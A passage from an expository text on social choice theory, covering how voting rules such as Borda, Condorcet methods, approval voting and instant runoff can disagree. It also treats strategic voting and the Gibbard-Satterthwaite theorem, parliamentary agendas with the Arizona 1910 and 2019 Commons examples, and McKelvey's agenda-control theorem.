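| A | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| B | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 | 101 |
| C | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 | 107 |
| D | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 | 136 |
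| E | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | – | 134 |

An option's Borda score is the sum of its row, because each voter gives it one point for every option they rank below it, or 3 points for second place out of five. D wins the Borda count by 136 to 134. But E beats every other option head-to-head, including D by 28 to 27, so E is the Condorcet winner.

Under approval voting, the result depends on how many options each voter approves as well as the rankings. If everyone approves only their favourite, A wins with 18 approvals. If everyone approves two options, D wins with 27, and if everyone approves three, E wins with all 55. B or C can also win if some voters approve one option and others approve two. All of these ballots are sincere, meaning that no voter approves an option without also approving every option they like more.

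### What each rule favours

Plurality suits a group that wants a simple count and will let the largest bloc win. It counts only first choices, so an option that two thirds of voters like least can win. A two-round runoff prevents this because the winner must beat at least one rival head-to-head.

Instant runoff does the same and also lets people support a minor candidate and still have a say between the leaders. Ranking a second choice cannot hurt a voter's first choice, because the ballot transfers only after the first choice is eliminated. But an option needs enough first-place votes to survive the early rounds, so E is eliminated first even though every voter ranks it in the top three.

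The Borda count favours the option with the best average position. Approval voting favours the option that the most voters find acceptable, by whatever standard each voter uses. The merit of a Condorcet winner is that no majority prefers any particular alternative to it.

The choice between D and E repeats the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. E wins more contests, while D wins some of its contests by more, notably the one against C. The mathematician Donald Saari defends Borda with an example of Condorcet's own, in which 81 voters rank three candidates:

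| Ranking | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 30 | 1 | 29 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

A is the Condorcet winner and beats B by 41 to 40, but B wins the Borda count by 109 to 101. Saari argues that some of these voters cancel out. Ten voters with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB form a perfect cycle, which gives no reason to prefer any candidate. The same is true of one voter with each of the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC. Removing these 33 voters leaves 20 who rank the candidates ABC and 28 who rank them BAC, so B should win.

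Twenty of the 30 voters in the larger cycle prefer A to B, so the argument that they cancel out works only if their views about C count in the choice between A and B. Arrow's independence condition rules this out. With the 55 ballots, the winner depends on whether C, which finishes third in the Borda count, stays in. If C withdraws, D loses the 43 points it earned against C and E loses only 36, so E wins by 98 to 93 even though no voter has changed their mind about D and E.

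Voting rules can disagree even without majority cycles. Haensch (2026), in *The Story Your Ballot Doesn't Tell*, placed three candidates on a left-right line and modelled the voters on a 2025 survey of American party affiliation, with each voter preferring closer candidates. Such preferences are single-peaked. The centre candidate would have beaten either rival head-to-head and also won the Borda count, but the left candidate won under plurality and the right candidate won under instant runoff.

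Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 followed a similar pattern. In Haensch's account, the Republican Nick Begich was the compromise candidate between the Democrat Mary Peltola and his fellow Republican Sarah Palin. He had too few first-choice votes to reach the final round, and Peltola won the instant runoff. She would also have won under plurality, while Begich would almost certainly have won a Borda count. Nineteen American states had banned ranked-choice voting by March 2026.

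In a runoff, a candidate can even lose because voters rank it higher. Suppose ten of the eighteen voters with the ranking ADECB move C from fourth place to first and vote CADEB. C won by instant runoff before, and this change doubles its first-place votes. But A now has only eight and drops out after E, and its ballots go to D, which keeps D in the race. B drops out next, and all its ballots also go to D, which beats C by 33 to 22.

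Voters can also get a result they prefer by staying at home. If nine of A's eighteen supporters miss the first round of a two-round runoff, B faces C instead of A in the second round, and C wins by 30 to 16. A's supporters all prefer C to B, who would have won if they had all voted. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method has this second fault when there are four or more candidates. Plurality and the Borda count have neither fault, because a ballot never gives an option more points than one ranked above it.

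### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The ten ballots that moved C to first place could also have been lies. Voters who really have the ranking ADECB prefer D to C, and by ranking C first they get D. All five rules offer some group in this electorate a similar opportunity:

| Rule | Honest winner | Who misreports | What they do | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | the 10 with CBEDA | vote for B | B, by 22 to 18 over A |
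| Two-round runoff | B | the 18 with ADECB | vote for D in the first round | D, by 29 to 26 over B |
| Instant runoff | C | the 18 with ADECB | rank DAECB | D, by 29 to 26 over B |
| Borda count | D | the 4 with EBDCA | rank EBCDA | E, by 134 to 132 over D |
| Black's procedure | E | the 18 with ADECB | rank ADCEB | D, by Borda count after a cycle |

The four voters in the Borda row like E best and prefer D to C. By swapping D and C on their ballots, they take four points from D and make E the winner. In the last row, the eighteen A supporters lower E below C, which creates a false cycle in which D beats C, C beats E and E beats D. The Borda count then decides the winner, and the A supporters get their second choice instead of their third.

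Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no cleverer rule would solve the problem. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter, in any profile, can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no rule can be strategy-proof and also meet these four conditions:

- Universal domain: the same condition as in Arrow's theorem.
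- Resoluteness: the rule always picks exactly one winner.
- The range constraint: at least three different options win in some profile or other.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter who always gets the option they like best among those that can win.

The theorem concerns a voter acting alone, while the groups in the table act together. But one voter has the same opportunity whenever the result is close enough. If two of the four E supporters have already swapped D and C, D and E are tied at 134 points, and a third supporter can decide the election by doing the same.

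The result is close enough to Arrow's theorem to be derived from it. Suppose a rule is strategy-proof and x wins. If one voter changes their ballot without moving x below any option it was above, x must still win. Suppose instead that the winner changed to y. A voter whose true ranking is the old ballot cannot gain by submitting the new one, so the old ballot ranks x above y. A voter whose true ranking is the new ballot cannot gain by submitting the old one, so the new ballot ranks y above x. The change therefore moved x below y, which contradicts the assumption.

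It follows that if an option can win at all, it wins whenever everyone ranks it first. The lecture notes *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026) make this a separate condition, unanimity, and compare it to the Pareto principle. The rule also implies a group ranking, in which x is above y if x wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot and each voter's order between them is kept. No third option z can win that vote, because z would still win after everyone moved x to first place, when x must win.

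Changing the order of the options below x and y does not affect the result, so this comparison depends only on how voters rank x against y, which is Arrow's independence condition. The Pareto principle holds because a unanimous favourite wins. Moving three options to the top in the same way shows that the comparisons cannot form a cycle. By Arrow's theorem, the group ranking must therefore be a dictator's. The winning option always comes first in that ranking, so the dictator determines the winner.

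Replacing rankings with grades does not eliminate strategic voting. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* notes that the result covers ballots of any kind. Choosing the option with the highest median grade, for example, makes exaggeration useless in many cases but not all. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on voting methods, five voters grade candidates from 0 to 4, and B wins with a median of 3 to A's 2. One voter's honest grades are 2 for A and 0 for B. By giving A a 4 instead, this voter raises A's median to 4, and A wins.

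Other rules also prevent strategic voting, but only in narrow cases. Majority rule is strategy-proof when there are two options, and Moulin showed in 1980 that choosing the median favourite is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. If five people want tax rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, the median is 30. The person who wants 40 gains nothing by claiming to want 50, because the median stays at 30. That person can move the median only by naming a rate below 30, which would lower it.

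### Leaving the choice to chance

Gibbard's 1973 theorem does not cover rules that use chance. Gibbard extended his analysis to rules that turn rankings into probabilities of winning in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). Such a rule is strategy-proof if no false ballot can raise a voter's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with their true ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules that are each either unilateral, meaning only one voter can affect the outcome, or duple, meaning only two fixed options can win.

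Drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over duple rules. The five options form ten possible pairs. On the 55 ballots, E wins four of these contests, D three, C two, B one and A none, so their chances of being chosen are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 per cent. However, the draw can leave the group with an option that everyone likes less than another available option.

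If the group requires that such an option never win, and there are at least three options and no ties in anyone's ranking, the only strategy-proof rules left are random dictatorships, in which the group draws one ballot at random and its first choice wins. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the winner, so no voter has a reason to name anything but their favourite. Anonymity requires that every ballot have the same chance of being drawn.

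Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a mechanism that uses only a little chance and respects unanimity is either manipulable or dictatorial. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no way of extending random dictatorship to voters with several favourites is both efficient and strategy-proof, even with a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness.

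Random dictatorship has some appeal as a form of fairness, because a minority of 40 per cent that would lose every majority vote gets its way 40 per cent of the time. *Lottery Voting* (2010), a blog post on Gibbard's paper, mentions several philosophical discussions of the idea, most notably one by Akhil Reed Amar in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1984.

The drawback is that the lottery gives no weight to compromise. With the 55 ballots, A has a 33 per cent chance of winning, B 22, C 18, D 16 and E 11. A has the best odds even though it loses every pairwise contest, and E has the worst even though it wins them all. A group that uses the lottery for many small decisions might accept this because the luck evens out, but it can't even out in a decision made only once.

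### Is strategic voting a defect?

Strategic votes can combine to produce a result that few people want. In the Borda count, D and E are the front-runners. Suppose the 28 voters who prefer E to D all move D to last place to help E, and the 27 who prefer D to E all move E to last place to help D. C then wins with 141 points, and D and E finish at the bottom with 90 and 80, even though 34 of the 55 voters prefer both D and E to C.

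Strategic voting also favours people who are well informed or well organised. A party with good polls can tell its supporters how to vote, while voters without such guidance cannot coordinate. Strategic voting also weakens the case for whichever rule a group has chosen. For example, a Condorcet method picks the Condorcet winner according to the ballots, but this is a reason to use it only if the ballots reflect voters' true preferences.

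However, the theorem shows only that an opportunity exists in some profile, not that it comes up often or that anyone would notice it. The four E supporters in the Borda count would need to know that D leads by two points out of 550. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that finding a successful false ballot is NP-hard for some rules, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Experiments by Glenn Harrison and Tanya McDaniel suggest that this kind of complexity protects the Kemeny rule, a Condorcet method, from strategic voting.

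NP-hardness is a weaker defence against strategic voting than it looks, because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in most elections. Under plurality, voters don't need to calculate anything, since they can see from a rough opinion poll which candidates have no chance.

Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue that some strategic voting is unobjectionable. They call it sincere manipulation when people vote for a compromise that they prefer to the option that would otherwise win. Examples are the Nader supporters who voted for Gore in 2000 to stop Bush, and the ten C supporters who vote for B under plurality to stop A. The E supporters who rank C above D in the Borda count misrepresent their preference between the two. Dowding and van Hees object only to this insincere manipulation, which plurality does not allow.

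When supporters of a minor candidate vote strategically for someone else, the published totals understate the minor candidate's support. This makes the candidate look hopeless at the next election as well.

Strategic voting can even improve the result. Under approval voting, approving a second choice can defeat a voter's favourite, so some people approve only one candidate (Sightline Institute, 2017). Suppose everyone in the 55-voter electorate starts by approving three options, and E leads D by 55 to 45. The 27 voters who prefer D to E stop approving E, which puts D ahead by 45 to 28. The 28 who prefer E then stop approving D, and E, the Condorcet winner, retakes the lead and wins by 28 to 27.

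Encyclopedia.pub attributes the general reason for this to a 2006 paper by Jean-François Laslier. Suppose voters know who the two front-runners are, and each approves the front-runner they prefer and everyone they like even more. If one of the two is the Condorcet winner, more than half the voters approve it. The only voters who approve a third candidate are those who prefer that candidate to the Condorcet winner, and they are always a minority. But the argument depends on voters knowing the real front-runners. If polls wrongly showed A and B as the front-runners, the same behaviour would elect B with 37 approvals.

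Strategic voting is a serious fault in a Borda count, where voters can hurt strong rivals by ranking them lower than they really prefer them, and a much smaller one under approval voting with reliable polls. It is rarely bad enough to be worth eliminating, because a group with three or more options and no limits on preferences would have to accept a dictator or a lottery to do so. Not knowing how others will vote makes strategic voting harder, but this protection is weakest in small bodies such as legislatures, where members know one another's views and can often predict how everyone else will vote on an amendment.

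## How parliamentary procedure turns proposals into a decision

An aggregation rule takes the options as given. The 55 voters in the previous section ranked five options and could not propose a sixth. Members of a parliament have to draft the options themselves, settle their wording and set the order of the votes. They also need a default, which is what happens if nothing passes, and a point at which the matter ends.

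Members often discover the options by talking. Jarnach, in *Negotiating the Arizona Constitution*, cites the political scientist James Fearon's point that a vote requires stated alternatives, and that a group may find out what they are through discussion. For example, a village council choosing between a swimming pool and a library may learn during the meeting that the school would open its own library to the public.

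Each amendment that members can accept or reject independently doubles the number of possible texts, so a bill with ten amendments has 1,024 possible versions. Comparing every pair would take 523,776 votes. A parliament instead takes eleven votes, one on each amendment and one on the final text. Members therefore never compare most of the versions directly, and the result can depend on which comparisons they make.

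### The steps of a motion

*Robert's Rules of Order*, which the American army officer Henry Martyn Robert first published in 1876, sets out a procedure that many societies and conventions follow. Legislatures have their own standing orders, but the main steps are similar.

A member first moves that the assembly do something definite, such as spend £5,000 on a new roof. Another member must second the motion, so the meeting doesn't spend time on ideas that interest only one person. The chair then repeats the motion word for word. Members can't make another main proposal until the assembly has dealt with this one, so everyone debates the same text.

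Members then debate the motion. Each member may speak on it twice in a day, for up to ten minutes each time, but may not speak a second time while someone who has not yet spoken wants the floor. These limits let a minority make its case before the vote and stop a few talkative members from using up the time.

During debate, a member may move to amend the motion by adding, removing or replacing words. The amendment must be germane, meaning it concerns the same subject as the motion. Otherwise members could attach a pay rise to the motion about the roof. The assembly votes on the amendment first, so members know the final wording when they vote on the motion. Members may also propose an amendment to the amendment, but Robert's Rules doesn't allow that second amendment to be amended, which keeps the question simple enough to follow.

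If a motion has parts that could each stand alone, a member may ask for a division of the question, a separate vote on each part. This protects members from having to accept something they dislike to get something they want, but it can also destroy a compromise. Suppose a motion would repair the roof and resurface the car park. One of three members wants only the roof and another wants only the car park, but each would rather have both than neither. The third wants to spend nothing. The whole motion passes by two votes to one, but each part fails by two to one on its own.

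Robert's Rules require a two-thirds vote to end debate when some members still want to speak. In the House of Commons a simple majority is enough, but at least 100 members must vote for it, and the Speaker can refuse to allow the vote if the minority has not had a fair hearing. Both rules protect the right to speak, though a two-thirds rule also lets a third of the members cause delay.

In the final vote, a proposal normally passes if a majority of those voting support it. A quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present, prevents a few people from deciding for everyone else.

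Finally, an assembly may reconsider a decision it has just made. Robert's Rules lets only a member who voted on the winning side propose this, and only on the same day or the next day of the session. Members can therefore correct a hasty mistake, but the losing side cannot reopen the question on its own. The Commons has a related rule against voting twice on the same question in a session. In March 2019 the Speaker, John Bercow, applied it to the government's twice-defeated agreement on leaving the European Union. He explained that he considered whether the essential thrust of a proposal had changed as well as its wording (Hansard, 2019).

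A limit on reopening questions prevents members from going round a majority cycle forever, but it also makes the outcome depend partly on where in the cycle they happen to stop.

### A dispute over voting order in Arizona

Constitutions and major laws usually go through more stages. Jarnach counts seven stages at which the 52 delegates to Arizona's 1910 constitutional convention considered each proposal, sitting in four different bodies. A proposal could fail at five of these stages. The bodies had different chairmen, which made it harder for one person to control the process.

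A provision that survived all this repeatedly had enough support to stay in the text, but another wording might have beaten it. Jarnach therefore goes a little too far in concluding that such a provision was clearly the will of the majority. Five chances to reject a proposal also make it more likely to be left out.

The convention's debate on labour rights shows why voting order matters. A proposed Section 29 gave people the right to form unions, to refuse to work and to boycott businesses. The delegate A. C. Baker moved to strike out the whole section, while Thomas Feeney moved to strike out only the later part, keeping the right to organise and to stop work. The chairman wanted to take Baker's motion first. Mulford Windsor objected that a majority might support the section once amended, but would never get the chance if they first had to vote on a version they disliked.

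To illustrate his point, suppose 20 delegates want the full section, 20 want none, and 12 want the shorter version but prefer nothing to the full one. Everyone in the first group prefers the shorter version to nothing, and everyone votes sincerely. If the delegates vote first on striking out the section, they remove it by 32 votes to 20. If they vote first on shortening it, they vote 32 to 20 to shorten it and then keep the shorter version by the same margin.

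The chairman gave way, and by the official record Feeney's motion passed. But he then put Baker's original motion to the vote as if nothing had changed, and the delegates struck out the entire section. The local newspaper reported that Feeney had lost, so even people in the room disagreed about what had happened. The delegates could have restored the section later, when the same people met as the full convention, but nobody proposed doing so. That may mean most of them opposed the section in any form or, as Jarnach suggests, that they were still confused.

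### The amendment and successive procedures

When several versions of a proposal compete, parliaments mainly use one of two procedures. Under the amendment procedure, members vote between two options, then between the winner and the next option on the agenda, and so on. Under the successive procedure, they vote yes or no on one option after another until one gets a majority. If all the others fail, the last option wins.

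Political scientists usually associate the amendment procedure with common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, and the successive procedure with the civil-law countries of continental Europe. Horan, in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, calls them the Anglo-American and Euro-Latin formats. Germany, France and Norway do use the successive procedure, but Sweden, Finland and Switzerland use the amendment procedure, voting on alternatives two at a time.

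In practice, legislatures often mix the successive and amendment procedures, as Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz pointed out in 1987. If members of the US Congress propose two incompatible amendments to a bill, they first vote yes or no on one and vote on the other only if the first fails, which resembles the successive procedure. They then choose between the resulting bill and the status quo in a final vote, as under the amendment procedure.

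Legislatures also need a rule for the order of votes. Anglo-American legislatures mostly follow precedence, so members vote on an amendment before the text it would change. Most European legislatures start with the proposal that departs furthest from a reference point, such as the original bill or the status quo.

Under the successive procedure, putting extreme proposals first can help the Condorcet winner pass. Suppose five council members are deciding how much to give a museum. Two favour £100,000, one favours £60,000, one favours £30,000 and one favours nothing. Their preferences are single-peaked, and each votes yes only to their favourite among the sums still available. If the vote on £100,000 comes first, it fails by three votes to two. The two members who wanted it then support £60,000, the Condorcet winner, which passes by three to two. If the vote on £60,000 came first, it would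 fail by four to one, because the members who wanted more or less would still hope for a sum they preferred.

The Swiss parliament does the opposite when it votes on proposals in pairs. It starts with the two proposals that differ least, puts the winner against the next most similar one, and leaves the largest differences until last.

### A bill that everyone prefers to the status quo

The amendment procedure can reject a bill that every member prefers to the status quo. Consider three voters with these rankings:

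| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | substitute | amended bill | bill | status quo |
| Voter 2 | amended bill | bill | status quo | substitute |
| Voter 3 | bill | status quo | substitute | amended bill |

The substitute is a completely different text on the same subject. The bill first meets the amendment, the winner meets the substitute, and the winner of that vote meets the status quo. If everyone votes sincerely, the votes go as follows:

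| Vote | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill against amended bill | amended bill | amended bill | bill | amended bill, 2–1 |
| Amended bill against substitute | substitute | amended bill | substitute | substitute, 2–1 |
| Substitute against status quo | substitute | status quo | status quo | status quo, 2–1 |

The status quo survives even though all three voters prefer the original bill, which violates the Pareto principle. The bill lost the first vote, so the voters never chose between it and the status quo. The substitute also changed the outcome without becoming law. If nobody had proposed it, the amended bill would have beaten the status quo by two votes to one.

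Strategic voters avoid this by reasoning backwards from the last vote. In that vote, the status quo would beat the substitute but lose to the amended bill, so a vote for the substitute in the second round is in effect a vote for the status quo. Voter 1 likes the substitute best but prefers the amended bill to the status quo, and so supports the amended bill in the second round. The amended bill wins that vote and the last one by two to one.

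If the bill won the first vote, voters 1 and 2 would also choose it over the status quo in the second, and it would become law. The first vote therefore decides whether the bill or the amended bill becomes law, and voters 1 and 2 prefer the amended bill.

Only voter 1 has to vote against a true preference, and only once. But voter 1 needs to know how the others rank the options, and may have to explain to supporters why they voted against their own favourite. Voter 3 gets their least preferred outcome. The result is also unstable, because voters 1 and 3 prefer the substitute to the new law and would switch to it at once if the rules let them start again.

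### What legislative agendas can choose

Horan asks what happens in general when everyone votes strategically. He treats an agenda as a sequence of yes-or-no votes, each of which rules out some options until only one remains. He assumes an odd number of voters who know one another's preferences and are never indifferent between two options.

He concentrates on what he calls simple agendas. In these, the next question depends only on which options remain, not on how members reached that point. Members also finish any contest they start between some of the options before voting on options that were not at risk. Most common procedures work this way. Exceptions include motions to divide the question and the US Congress's occasional practice of amending a bill and its substitute in parallel before choosing between them.

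Horan proves that a simple agenda can produce a method of choosing exactly when the method meets two conditions. First, removing an option that loses to every other option head-to-head never changes the result. Second, the options can always be split into two groups, which may overlap as long as neither contains the other, so that applying the method to each group and then holding a majority vote between the two winners gives the same result as applying the method to all the options.

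In the three-voter example, the first group consists of the bill, the substitute and the status quo, and the second consists of the amended bill, the substitute and the status quo. Strategic voters choose the bill from the first and the amended bill from the second, and then choose the amended bill over the bill. Other splits can fail. If the amended bill is grouped with the substitute, and the bill with the status quo, voters choose the substitute and the bill, and then the bill over the substitute. Horan's condition requires only one split to work, unlike Charles Plott's path independence, which requires every split to give the same answer. Majority voting cannot meet Plott's requirement when there are cycles.

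He also shows which options an agenda puts at a disadvantage. Under the amendment procedure with three or more options, the last option wins only if it is the Condorcet winner. If a majority prefers some other option, that majority can carry it through every vote and win at the end, so strategic voters will not let the last option win. Under the successive procedure, the last two options both have this disadvantage. Every agenda that takes options in a fixed order of priority puts at least one option at this disadvantage, but agendas that start with the most extreme proposals need not.

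This is why the status quo could not survive strategic voting in the example, where it was last on the agenda and lost to the bill. Parliaments commonly put the status quo last. People often assume that this protects it, and with sincere voters it can, because the last option has to win only one vote. With strategic voters who know one another's preferences, the status quo survives only if a majority prefers it to each alternative on the agenda.

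The amendment procedure has another advantage when voters are strategic. Jeffrey Banks showed in 1985 that it always leads to an uncovered option, meaning that no other option both beats it and beats everything it beats. If everyone prefers the bill to the status quo, then the bill also beats everything the status quo beats, so the status quo is covered and cannot win.

The successive procedure does not guarantee this. Suppose the same three voters vote first on whether to keep the status quo, then on the substitute, then on the amended bill, and the bill passes if all three are rejected. A majority prefers the amended bill to the bill, so rejecting the substitute would lead to the amended bill. A majority also prefers the substitute to the amended bill, so rejecting the status quo would lead to the substitute. Voters 2 and 3 prefer the status quo to the substitute, so they vote to keep it,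 even though all three voters prefer the bill to the status quo.

Simple agendas meet versions of two of May's conditions for majority rule. They treat voters alike, and a winning option never loses because a voter ranks it higher, though this can happen under instant runoff. However, no agenda with more than two options can treat the options alike. Parliamentary procedure reaches a decision even in a majority cycle because it gives some options a better place in the agenda than others. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reason for the order. An order set by a rule that members adopted before they knew the proposals is easier to defend than one that someone chose to get a particular result.

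### The Commons votes of March and April 2019

The House of Commons tried a different method in 2019, when it could not agree on how Britain should leave the European Union. It had rejected the government's agreement by 230 votes in January and by 149 in March. Oliver Letwin, a Conservative backbencher, then persuaded it to hold indicative votes, which test support for a range of options without making law. Bercow selected eight of sixteen proposals for 27 March, and members voted for or against each one. On 1 April they voted on four more motions, which repeated or revised earlier ones. Hansard gives the results for 27 March, and Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st April 2019* (2019) reproduces the official record for the second round:

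| Proposal | 27 March, for–against | 1 April, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent customs union with the EU | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Public vote to confirm any agreement | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Common Market 2.0: single market and a customs arrangement | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Cancelling withdrawal if the only alternative is no deal | 184–293 | 191–292 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237–307 | – |
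| Leaving without a deal on 12 April | 160–400 | – |
| Temporary trade terms if there is no agreement | 139–422 | – |
| Single market without a customs union | 65–377 | – |

Every proposal failed in both rounds. (The party totals for the first customs union vote in Parallel Parliament's *EU* (2019) add up to 265–271, one vote different on each side from the result that Bercow announced.)

As the Conservative member Julian Lewis pointed out that evening, members did not have to choose between the eight options, and the House rejected them all. Under the amendment or successive procedure, rejecting one option brings members closer to another, but here a vote against the customs union did not advance any other option. The House even rejected leaving without a deal, which would happen on 12 April if nobody agreed on anything else.

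Separate yes-or-no votes show which options members were willing to support that day, but not which of two options they preferred, so these figures are not evidence of a majority cycle. If three voters have the rankings xyz, yxz and zyx, y is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. Yet if each says yes only to their favourite, all three options fail by two votes to one. If each also says yes to their second choice, both x and y pass, and the group still has no decision.

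The timing made compromise harder. The rules for 1 April, in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2019), gave members half an hour to record their votes on all the motions, and the Speaker announced the results afterwards. Like the council that votes on £60,000 first, members had to decide whether to support a second choice before they knew whether their favourite had failed.

The party totals suggest that this mattered. On 1 April, 32 Scottish National Party members voted for Common Market 2.0, but none is recorded as voting either way on the customs union, which lost by three votes. Support from four of them would have carried it. Five Liberal Democrats and the only Green member voted against the customs union. Five days earlier, the Green and eleven Liberal Democrats had voted against leaving without a deal, and no member of either party had voted for it. If the six who opposed the customs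 union preferred it to no deal, as seems likely, and had voted accordingly, it would have passed by 279 votes to 270. They may have had good reasons not to, since passing it could have weakened the case for a public vote, which they wanted more.

Members disagreed about which proposal had done best. Anna Soubry counted the votes in favour, which put the public vote first with 268. Angela Eagle compared the margins of defeat, which were 8 votes for the customs union and 27 for the public vote. The second-round results allowed the same disagreement. On 29 March, between the two rounds, the government's withdrawal agreement received 286 votes, more than any of the indicative motions, but TheyWorkForYou records 344 against it. Its total is also hard to compare with the others because, according to TheyWorkForYou, only 15 members were absent for that vote, compared with 113 for the first vote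 on the customs union.

The first round was still somewhat useful for finding the more popular options. Bercow understood that its designers expected it to produce a shortlist, and Margaret Beckett, who had proposed the public vote, expected members to rank the remaining options afterwards. But the second round used separate yes-or-no votes again. A ranked ballot or the amendment procedure would have produced a winner, though the amendment procedure would also have required someone to choose the order of the votes.

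## Agenda control and the stability of legislatures

The amendment procedure always produces a winner, but someone has to decide which proposals members vote on and in what order. In many legislatures this agenda setter is a committee chair, a party leader or the government. When majority preferences cycle, the setter can get outcomes well beyond what most members want, even though each proposal still needs a majority.

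Suppose three members share 100 units by majority vote, and member 1 sets the agenda:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 34 | 33 | 33 | – |
| First proposal | 40 | 0 | 60 | 1 and 3 |
| Second proposal | 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |

If everyone votes sincerely, both proposals pass by two votes to one. Member 3 helps take everything from member 2, who then accepts a single unit because it is better than nothing. Members 2 and 3 would both prefer the starting division, but member 1 doesn't put it to a vote.

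### McKelvey's theorem

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a setter can have the same power over ordinary legislation. In his model, a policy is a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. Each member has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. If there is only one issue, the median member's ideal point is the Condorcet winner, so the setter has no cycle to exploit. With two or more issues, a majority almost always prefers some other policy to any given one. McKelvey showed that a finite series of majority votes can then lead from any policy to any other. A setter who faces sincere voters can therefore get whatever outcome she likes.

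Suppose three legislators, A, B and C, are deciding how many millions to spend on roads and schools. A's ideal point is (1, 5), meaning 1 million for roads and 5 million for schools. B's is (3, 1) and C's is (5, 3). The status quo is (3, 3), and the setter proposes (4.9, 1.1). B and C are each 2 units away from the status quo and about 1.9 from the proposal, so it passes. The setter then proposes (6.4, 4.1), which A and C slightly prefer to (4.9, 1.1). After two votes, the legislature spends more on roads than anyone wants, and all three would prefer (5, 3) to the result.

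The setter can find such proposals by using mirror images. The mirror image of (3, 3) across the line through B's and C's ideal points is (5, 1). Every point between the two is closer to both B's and C's ideal points than (3, 3) is. A proposal just short of the mirror image therefore gives B and C a tiny gain while moving the policy to the far side of the line. When the ideal points form a triangle, the setter can always move the policy further from the middle in this way across at least one of its sides.

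The exceptions require a perfect balance of ideal points. A median line is a line with no more than half the ideal points on either side of it. A policy is unbeatable only if every median line passes through it. For example, this happens when one of five members is exactly in the centre and the other four form two pairs, with the members of each pair directly opposite each other across the centre. A slight change in one member's views usually destroys the balance.

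In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) describe how their colleagues reacted to this theorem and similar ones. Some offered committee chairs advice on manipulating their committees. Others feared that if any outcome is possible under majority rule, politics has no regularities for a science to explain.

But the theorem concerns what a setter can do under very favourable conditions. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, set out the main ones:

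- The setter knows every member's preferences, and members support a proposal even if they barely prefer it.
- Members vote sincerely.
- The status quo enters the first vote, not the last.
- The setter can make any number of proposals, and each can differ from the one before by any amount.

The setter also has a monopoly on making proposals. Real legislatures are more stable than the theorem suggests, and most explanations for this start by dropping one of these assumptions.

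### Structure-induced equilibrium

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued around 1980 that legislatures are stable because their rules prevent most of the votes that would overturn an existing policy. Committees have separate jurisdictions and amendments must be germane, so members often decide one issue at a time. A structure-induced equilibrium is a policy that no proposal allowed by the rules can defeat, even though some other policy would defeat it if the rules allowed a vote between them.

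Suppose legislators A, B and C want to spend 1, 3 and 5 million on roads, respectively, and 5, 1 and 3 million on schools. In an open vote, the policy (3, 3), which spends 3 million on each, loses to (4, 2), which is closer to what both B and C want. But if members may change only one figure at a time, nothing beats (3, 3). A and B oppose spending more than 3 million on roads, and B and C oppose spending less. A majority also opposes any change to spending on schools.

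The same rule also brings the policy back to (3, 3) from other starting points. If the policy starts at (4, 2), A and B vote to cut road spending to 3 million, and A and C then vote to raise school spending to 3 million.

A group cannot always reach a stable policy by majority vote. Fiorina and Shepsle give an example with four members and five options. Four of the options form a majority cycle, and every member ranks the fifth in third place. The fifth option ties two to two with each of the others, so it survives if it is the status quo, but the group never moves to it from another option.

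William Riker objected in 1980 that members also choose the rules by vote. A majority that dislikes a policy can change the rules that protect it, so the instability moves from policies to rules. The three legislators show how this could happen. They could vote separately on roads and schools, but they could also vote separately on the total budget and on the difference between the two figures. Each way of dividing the question makes a different policy stable:

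| What members vote on separately | Stable policy | Who prefers it to the policy in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Roads, and schools | (3, 3) | – |
| Roads plus schools, and roads minus schools | (4, 2) | B and C |
| Twice roads minus schools, and roads plus twice schools | (4.2, 3.4) | A and C |

A and B prefer (3, 3) to (4.2, 3.4), so the majorities form a cycle. If the legislators judged these rules only by their effect on this budget, no rule would be a stable choice either. The last division is artificial, but legislatures do argue about whether to settle the total before its parts.

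Losers can also upset a stable policy without changing the voting rules. Fiorina and Shepsle mention inventing new options, changing how people think about a question, and taking the decision to a different body.

Riker was right that rules can't be the ultimate source of stability, but they can still be more stable than policies. A rule applies to many future decisions, so B and C can't be sure that the division that helps them this year will help them next year. Many assemblies also require more than a simple majority to change their rules. Rules can therefore keep a policy in place for a long time, though members who know exactly what they would gain from changing the rules have a reason to try.

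### Strategic voters and the uncovered set

Sincere voters lose out to a setter because they ignore what she will propose next. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, use an example with four policies to show how much difference looking ahead can make. The setter does not vote, and z is the status quo:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
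| Setter | w | x | y | z |
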